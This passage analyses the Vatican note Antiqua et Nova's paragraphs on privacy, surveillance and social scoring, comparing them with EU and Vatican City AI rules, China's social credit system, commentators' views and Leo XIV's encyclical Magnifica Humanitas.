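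The EU's data protection law comes closer to Francis's caution about delegating judgments to algorithms. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The ban also has vague terms. Whether two contexts are "unrelated" is usually a matter of degree, which the Commission leaves to case-by-case assessment. Rewards are also hard to classify. If a delivery platform gives its best jobs to highly rated drivers, the other drivers are worse off, even though nobody intended to penalise them.

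Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, but by early 2026 none had announced any action under it. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the ban in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force and raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The Slovenian regulator AKOS writes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the two additions concern intimate images made without consent and material depicting child sexual abuse.

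The same amendment delayed duties by 16 months for a group of "high-risk" uses that typically includes credit scoring. Those duties cover risk management, transparency and human oversight. The EU's ban on the extreme cases remains, but the man with the old debt is likely to meet the everyday scoring affected by the delay.

### Vatican City's own rules

Six weeks before the date of the note, Vatican City adopted AI rules for its own administration. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, in *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), issued them by decree on 16 December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. Article 4 lists seven prohibitions, and social scoring is not among them. It forbids AI systems that:

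- draw general "anthropological" inferences with discriminatory effects on a person;
- use subliminal manipulation that can cause physical or psychological harm;
- shut people with disabilities out of AI and its functions;
- create social inequalities through data processing, degrading human dignity and violating fundamental human principles;
- compromise the city state's security or public order and encourage crime;
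- have aims contrary to the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the work of the city's government;
- conflict with anything else in the guidelines.

The first and fourth come closest to paragraph 94. Either could apply to a score that sorted people by ethnic origin, but an accurate and unprejudiced score based on an old debt might well fall outside both. The Commission mentions neither forgiveness nor the chance to change.

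The last item is important because it turns the duties in the other articles into prohibitions. Under Article 10, the human official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for any administrative decision that involved AI. Under Article 11, AI must not limit the decision-making power of those who manage staff. Article 12, the strictest, allows courts to use AI only for organising their work and for legal research, and leaves every decision about the law, the facts and the evidence to the magistrate. A judge in Vatican City therefore could not let software assess whether a defendant will reoffend, one of the uses that worried Francis in the peace message.

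The rules are more definite than the note on this point because they specify who must decide, while the note specifies only what the decision must not exclude. But they apply only to the city state's government, courts, staff and contractors. Interaksyon's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* reports that they do not cover the entire Roman Curia, the Church's central administration. The two dicasteries that wrote the note do not appear among the bodies the rules bind. Article 13 also leaves the use of AI in security to a separate regulation, so the rules contain little about surveillance.

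### Social credit in China

The Italian version of paragraph 94 calls the practice *credito sociale* and the Spanish *crédito social*, each followed by the English words "social scoring" in brackets. Both phrases mean "social credit", the usual name for China's system. The English version omits the word "credit", although Francis had used it in the English text of the peace message. Italian and Spanish readers are therefore more likely than English readers to think of China, and probably of a state that gives every citizen a single score and uses it to decide what they may do.

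China has no such score, and its national government has never planned one. The social credit system mostly tracks whether companies comply with regulations and lets government agencies share the results. Banks can use the records to judge small businesses that have little credit history. Some local governments have run scoring schemes for individuals, but people join voluntarily, and a good score earns benefits such as cheaper bus fares or a library card without a deposit. Since 2021 the authorities have published catalogues, updated every year, that list which data public credit assessments may use and which rewards and penalties are permitted.

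The system also offers "credit repair", which lets those with a bad record correct errors or improve their standing by complying better. This is a formal version of the second chance Francis asked for, though it mainly serves companies and their senior executives.

The harshest part for individuals is a court blacklist of people who evade judgments in bad faith. People on the list cannot fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Stories that universities rejected students because their parents were on the list are false. Paragraph 94 gives good reasons to worry about the list, especially where a parent's conduct limits a child's schooling. But the note's definition of social scoring covers an AI credit check at a bank in Milan and not a blacklisting that a court carries out without AI.

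## Responses from commentators and from Pope Leo XIV, 2025 to 2026

Most commentators on *Antiqua et Nova* wrote about its comparison of human and artificial intelligence, or about work, education and war, and passed over its five paragraphs on privacy, surveillance and social scoring (90 to 94). The few who discussed those paragraphs mostly liked them, though one thought the note as a whole lacked a political perspective. Pope Leo XIV supplied part of that perspective in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later.

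### How new the paragraphs are

The warmest response came from the Argentine jurist Lafferriere (2025), whose *Apuntes sobre la nota de la Santa Sede sobre inteligencia artificial* comments on only two subjects from the note, privacy and whether AI can count as a person. He called paragraphs 90 to 94 a novelty in the magisterium and a fairly clear stand in favour of privacy.

The Second Vatican Council had affirmed the right to privacy sixty years earlier. Lafferriere mentions that the note cites the Council, so he probably meant that its treatment of data was new. If so, he is largely right, because none of the older texts in the footnotes argues that personal data gives its holder power over someone's inner life, or discusses what AI can infer from a little information. But the passage he quotes at greatest length, on social scoring, is the least original of the five, because Francis had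 already said nearly all of it in 2023.

He also overstates how firm paragraph 94 is. He writes that the note opposes social credit systems "en forma muy específica" (very specifically). The paragraph rejects identifying a person with a set of data, but it calls only for caution about delegating judgements to algorithms. A legislator relying on his summary might wrongly expect a call for a ban.

### Whether the note has a politics

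Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, wrote in May 2025 that the section on data protection was clear and accessible, like most of the practical chapters. He thought the note lacked a political perspective and any discussion of how to get from ethics to design. He agreed with the dicasteries that a few companies hold too much power over AI, and asked what anyone could do about it and how AI could become a public good.

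The app that logs a woman's location every few minutes illustrates the complaint about design. A developer who read paragraphs 90 to 94 and wanted to comply would learn that the log may reveal a user's conscience and that nobody should exploit it, but not whether to keep the log on the phone instead of the company's server, delete it after a day, or record only the city. Those choices determine how much power the company has before it forms any purpose that could be judged morally.

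Filipović's criticism of the note's politics is a little too harsh. The dicasteries give regulators a role in paragraph 93, and in paragraph 110 they ask governments, companies, families and international organisations each to act at their own level. He objects that they ignore global regulation even in the section on war, but they back a ban on autonomous weapons there. Still, they never explain which regulator should watch for surveillance overreach, or what it could do to a company richer than the state that employs it.

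In another criticism, Filipović argues that relationships with machines also change how people see themselves and the world, so an account of human beings as relational should address them. This has consequences for privacy that he did not discuss. Paragraph 90 describes data as an expression of that relational nature, but someone who confides in a chatbot every night produces very intimate data without relating to another person. Thomas Banchoff, writing in Commonweal in 2025, expected AI agents to seem more like caring people as they gained access to messages, purchases and location histories. If so, personal data would help machines win people's trust, and people would then probably tell them more. Paragraphs 90 to 94 do not address this.

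*The Vatican's AI Ethics Trajectory* (2025), from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, offers a more political reading, presenting the Vatican as a counterweight to both corporate dominance and state surveillance. The essay describes the note as more specific and closer to policy than the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a broad declaration that the Pontifical Academy for Life issued in 2020 with companies including Microsoft and IBM.

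The note criticises concentrated corporate power and tells those responsible for surveillance not to exceed their authority, so this reading is right about the note's general direction. The evidence for a policy is weaker. Word on Fire does not discuss paragraphs 90 to 94. It credits the Vatican with raising biometric surveillance in the debate over the EU's AI Act, but the papal texts it cites there date from 2015 and 2019, before the Act's first draft appeared in 2021. Filipović's description fits the note better.

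### What the summaries leave out

Banchoff reported in Commonweal that global media coverage had focused on the note's call for oversight and regulation in areas from work and education to warfare. His own list of its policy concerns includes misinformation, biased data, health and security, but not privacy. Nicholas Sawicki's *A Gift on Artificial Intelligence* mentions privacy once, in a list of challenges. A 2026 article in Global Catholic summarising the note's practical chapters mentions education, health care, labour, social relations and war. These summaries give little indication that the note discusses surveillance.

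The same article also states that Francis commissioned the note. The closing formula of the Vatican's text mentions no commission.

Travagnin (2026), in *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"*, compares the note with Buddhist and Confucian thought. She finds that Christians and Confucians agree that human beings are fundamentally relational, while Buddhists understand relationships somewhat differently. She never mentions privacy either, but the note's argument for privacy in paragraph 90 begins from the claim that human beings are relational, so people outside the Church could accept its first step without accepting Catholic theology.

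### What Leo XIV repeated and what he added

An encyclical outranks a note, so it matters which parts of *Antiqua et Nova* Leo XIV cites in his. In paragraph 97 of the encyclical, he declines to treat AI comprehensively because "authoritative contributions" already exist, and his footnote lists the note first among them. Elsewhere he cites its paragraphs on ends and means (41), responsibility (44 and 45), work (67), the environment (96) and war (99 and 103). He does not cite its section on privacy and surveillance (90 to 94) in his passages on data, scoring and social control. The only line about surveillance he takes from the note is in paragraph 67, on workers.

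The most memorable words of paragraph 94 reappear in paragraph 102 of the encyclical, but Leo XIV credits them to Francis's 2023 address to the Minerva Dialogues. Francis had said that algorithms must not exclude mercy or forgiveness, whereas Leo XIV writes that automated systems do not know these things. A bank could satisfy Francis by programming its model to ignore old debts. That would probably not satisfy Leo XIV, who adds in paragraph 103 that compassion, mercy and forgiveness must be real political actions and that someone must bear responsibility for the judgement.

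| Subject | *Antiqua et Nova* | What Leo XIV added |
|---|---|---|
| Data as power | It can give others power over a person (90) | That power extends to influencing behaviour and controlling what people see (171) |
| Automated decisions | Caution, and no exclusion of mercy (94) | People must be able to understand and challenge them (105, 164) |
| Surveillance | Forbidden aims, regulators, public accountability (93) | Recourse, and proportionate limits on intrusive technologies (171) |
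| Corporate power | A few companies hold too much (53) | Regulated ownership of data, and data as a shared good (108) |
| Data from poorer regions | Not discussed in paragraphs 90 to 94 | People should decide how others use it (178) |

### Decisions that people can challenge

In paragraph 104, Leo XIV came closest to answering Filipović's question about design. He argued that every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, so people must examine how developers built a system as well as how it is used. If developers build a credit model that counts defaults but leaves out six years of steady work, they have already shaped the assessment of the applicant before any loan officer opens the file. The pope was building on the note, and he cites its paragraph 41.

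He then required clear responsibility at every stage, from designers to users. Someone must be able to justify a decision and, where necessary, put right the harm it caused. Paragraph 164 applies this to credit, hiring and access to services, where decisions must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight".

This helps Ben, whom the authorities detained because of Adam's tattoo picture, much more than the note did. A right to challenge a decision belongs to anyone the decision affects, so Ben can use it even though none of the data came from him.

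But a right to challenge a decision does not guarantee a different outcome. The man with the eight-year-old default could ask the bank to explain its 20% estimate and have a person review the refusal, but the reviewer could refuse him again. Leo XIV does not suggest how long a default should count against a borrower. People also cannot challenge decisions they never hear about, such as an employer's choice to show a job advertisement only to people under forty.

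### Social control without prohibitions

Leo XIV addresses some of this hidden influence in paragraph 171. Much like the dicasteries, he begins with the traces that people leave through their movements, purchases, relationships and preferences, and the power that these traces give to others. He adds that control also works through "the architecture of visibility", meaning what a system amplifies or hides, rewards or penalises. He thinks this leads to conformity and self-censorship.

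Leo XIV concludes that digital freedom concerns the public as well as each person's "interiority". He does not mention Antiqua et Nova at this point, but the sentence in effect corrects the note's emphasis on privacy as a boundary around the inner life. For example, a social network could rank posts about trade unions so low that almost nobody sees them. A warehouse worker who writes about his union might then get no replies for months and give up. The note's account of privacy barely covers his case, because nobody has forbidden him to write or discovered a secret about him.

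Paragraph 171 also calls for "proportionate limits" on intrusive technologies. The note's test for surveillance looks at aims, and proportionality was the main thing missing from it. Police who want the records of every phone near a murder scene would also have to consider whether the intrusion is too great for what they hope to learn. *When Protection Becomes Surveillance*, a Jesuit article from SJES, similarly argues that AI can serve legitimate purposes but that prevention can turn into perpetual suspicion. The pope did not work through a case, however, so a court or legislature still has to decide what counts as proportionate.

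Gas-Aixendri (2026), in *From Dignitatis Humanae to Magnifica Humanitas*, sees the encyclical as an extension of the Council's 1965 declaration on religious freedom. The Council wanted to protect conscience mainly from the state, and she thinks Leo XIV also wants to protect it from technological power. She compares this with the *forum internum* in European human rights law, the inner sphere in which people adopt, keep or abandon their convictions. The law protects this sphere absolutely but may restrict how people express those convictions.

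The comparison is useful, but a rule based on it would be too broad, because newspapers, schools and sermons all influence how people form their convictions, and no court could forbid every such influence. Proportionate limits are weaker than absolute protection but much easier to apply. Gas-Aixendri herself writes that the inner sphere becomes a matter of public concern only "in a certain sense", and she looks to education and open communication as well as law.

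### Who should control data

In paragraph 108, Leo XIV partly answered Filipović's question about how AI could become a public good. He argued that because data is the product of many contributors, its ownership cannot be left solely in private hands, and that people should find creative ways to manage it as a common or shared good. He based this on the universal destination of goods, the Catholic principle that the earth's goods exist for everyone and that private property is subordinate to that purpose. According to Global Catholic, no earlier papal document had stated so clearly that the distribution of data is a matter of justice.

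In a 2023 book, the Harvard human rights scholar Mathias Risse argued from secular premises for a similar view of data. He welcomes the pope's argument because American law treats data as a private commodity, although many people contribute to it and its uses affect the public. Like the legal scholar Viljoen, he wants both social justice and individual rights to govern data.

In paragraph 178, by contrast, Leo XIV calls for giving individuals back their data and the ability to decide who uses it, how, and for whose benefit. This is his remedy for what he describes as a new colonialism that extracts health data, genetic maps and demographic information from fragile regions, often under the pretext of aid or research.

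A foreign company might collect blood samples from 5,000 people in a poor district and train a model that predicts a hereditary disease. If the samples are a shared good, the district might decide together to allow the research in return for cheap treatment, but its council could also vote to share everyone's results, including those of a woman who wants nobody to know hers. If each person decides instead, 200 people could withdraw, but the company could still make predictions about them from their relatives' samples. One reasonable way to combine the two paragraphs, which Leo XIV does not propose, is to let individuals control the records that identify them and let communities control what others do with the combined data.

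Risse makes a broader version of this objection. He finds the encyclical strong on principles but weak on institutions, and notes that it never describes how data would be governed as a common good. Leo XIII, by contrast, endorsed trade unions as a concrete response to industrial capitalism. Filipović demanded a politics, and the encyclical offers a direction and some procedural rights, but still no institution with the power to enforce them.

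Risse turns to two speeches by Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, for more specific proposals. These include holding platform heads personally liable for harm, forcing companies to disclose how their algorithms work, and ending online anonymity by linking every account to a digital identity wallet. Risse does not claim that each proposal is the best available. The last one is specific but still creates a privacy risk, because attaching an identity to every account would make it easier to find out who belongs to which religious group online, one of the dangers the dicasteries raised in paragraph 90.

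Public control has a similar weakness. *La IA no es neutral*, a Spanish commentary from the Comillas pontifical university, interprets the pope's call to "disarm" AI as a call to place it under public control. In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, the pope is less specific, asking people to free technology from monopolies and open it to debate. A state that took over a company's location logs would end the monopoly but could watch its citizens more closely than before.

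Global Catholic reports that on 16 May 2026 Leo XIV set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies, including the two that issued *Antiqua et Nova*. The commission deals with the Church's internal governance and has no authority over companies.

### What privacy lawyers expect

Brian Hengesbaugh, a privacy lawyer at Baker McKenzie, argued in *How Pope Leo's encyclical letter could influence emerging global AI regulation* (September 2026) that the encyclical would implicitly reinforce laws on privacy, credit reporting and automated decisions. He relies mainly on paragraphs 171 and 164. He points out that the world has about 1.4 billion Catholics, many of them legislators, judges and business leaders, and that the pope had recently spoken to a network of Catholic legislators about the need for robust legal frameworks.

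This describes a way to gain influence but offers no evidence yet that any law has changed. The EU's delay of its credit-scoring duties even took effect two months after the encyclical's release, though legislators had presumably settled most of it beforehand. The modest word "reinforce" is probably right. In a newsletter for privacy professionals, *An AI Governance Reading of Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical* similarly recommends citing the pope alongside legal and technical sources to deepen an argument, never to replace it.

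Hengesbaugh's quotation from paragraph 171 also skips the sentences about visibility and self-censorship, going straight from discrimination in credit and employment to the call for clear rules. The part he quotes matches existing privacy and credit law well. Addressing the omitted concerns would require more than those laws, because a company could follow every rule on personal data and still decide whose posts anyone sees.

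### Whether China is the unnamed target

In *Is China the elephant in the room of Pope's AI doctrine?* (May 2026), the news site Decode39 argued that China was the "unspoken but unavoidable reference point" of the encyclical. It said the warnings about profiling, behavioural management and centralised power fit China more precisely than they fit Western technology companies, whose conduct can be challenged legally. It cited China's social credit system and its exports of surveillance equipment.

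The passages on who holds power make this hard to accept. In paragraph 5, Leo XIV writes that the main drivers of technological development today are private, often transnational, and able to outmatch many governments. In paragraph 95, he adds that control over platforms, data and computing power in many cases "does not rest with States". In paragraph 170, just before the passage on social control, he criticises platforms that exploit users' weaknesses to hold their attention. A reader looking for an unnamed target in these paragraphs would more naturally think of large technology companies.

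The Chinese examples also don't fit closely, since the social credit system mainly concerns companies. Paragraph 178 concerns outsiders who take health data from poor regions, which is different from exporting cameras to a foreign government, though those exports may well help that government repress people.

Other commentators interpret the same silence differently. Risse finds the failure to name China striking, suggests it may result from the Church's negotiations with Beijing, and thinks it makes the encyclical less morally clear. Global Catholic sees an American target, a civil religion that merges God, country and market. The pope's silence is poor evidence for any of these readings, since it is compatible with all of them.

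Decode39 retreats from its headline and concludes that it would be a misreading to treat the encyclical as simply a case against China. Its better argument, which holds whether or not Leo XIV had China in mind, is that the pope's standards require independent courts or regulators. People can challenge an automated decision only if one of these bodies is independent enough to overturn it. Where the state controls both the courts and the data, a right of recourse against the state means very little.
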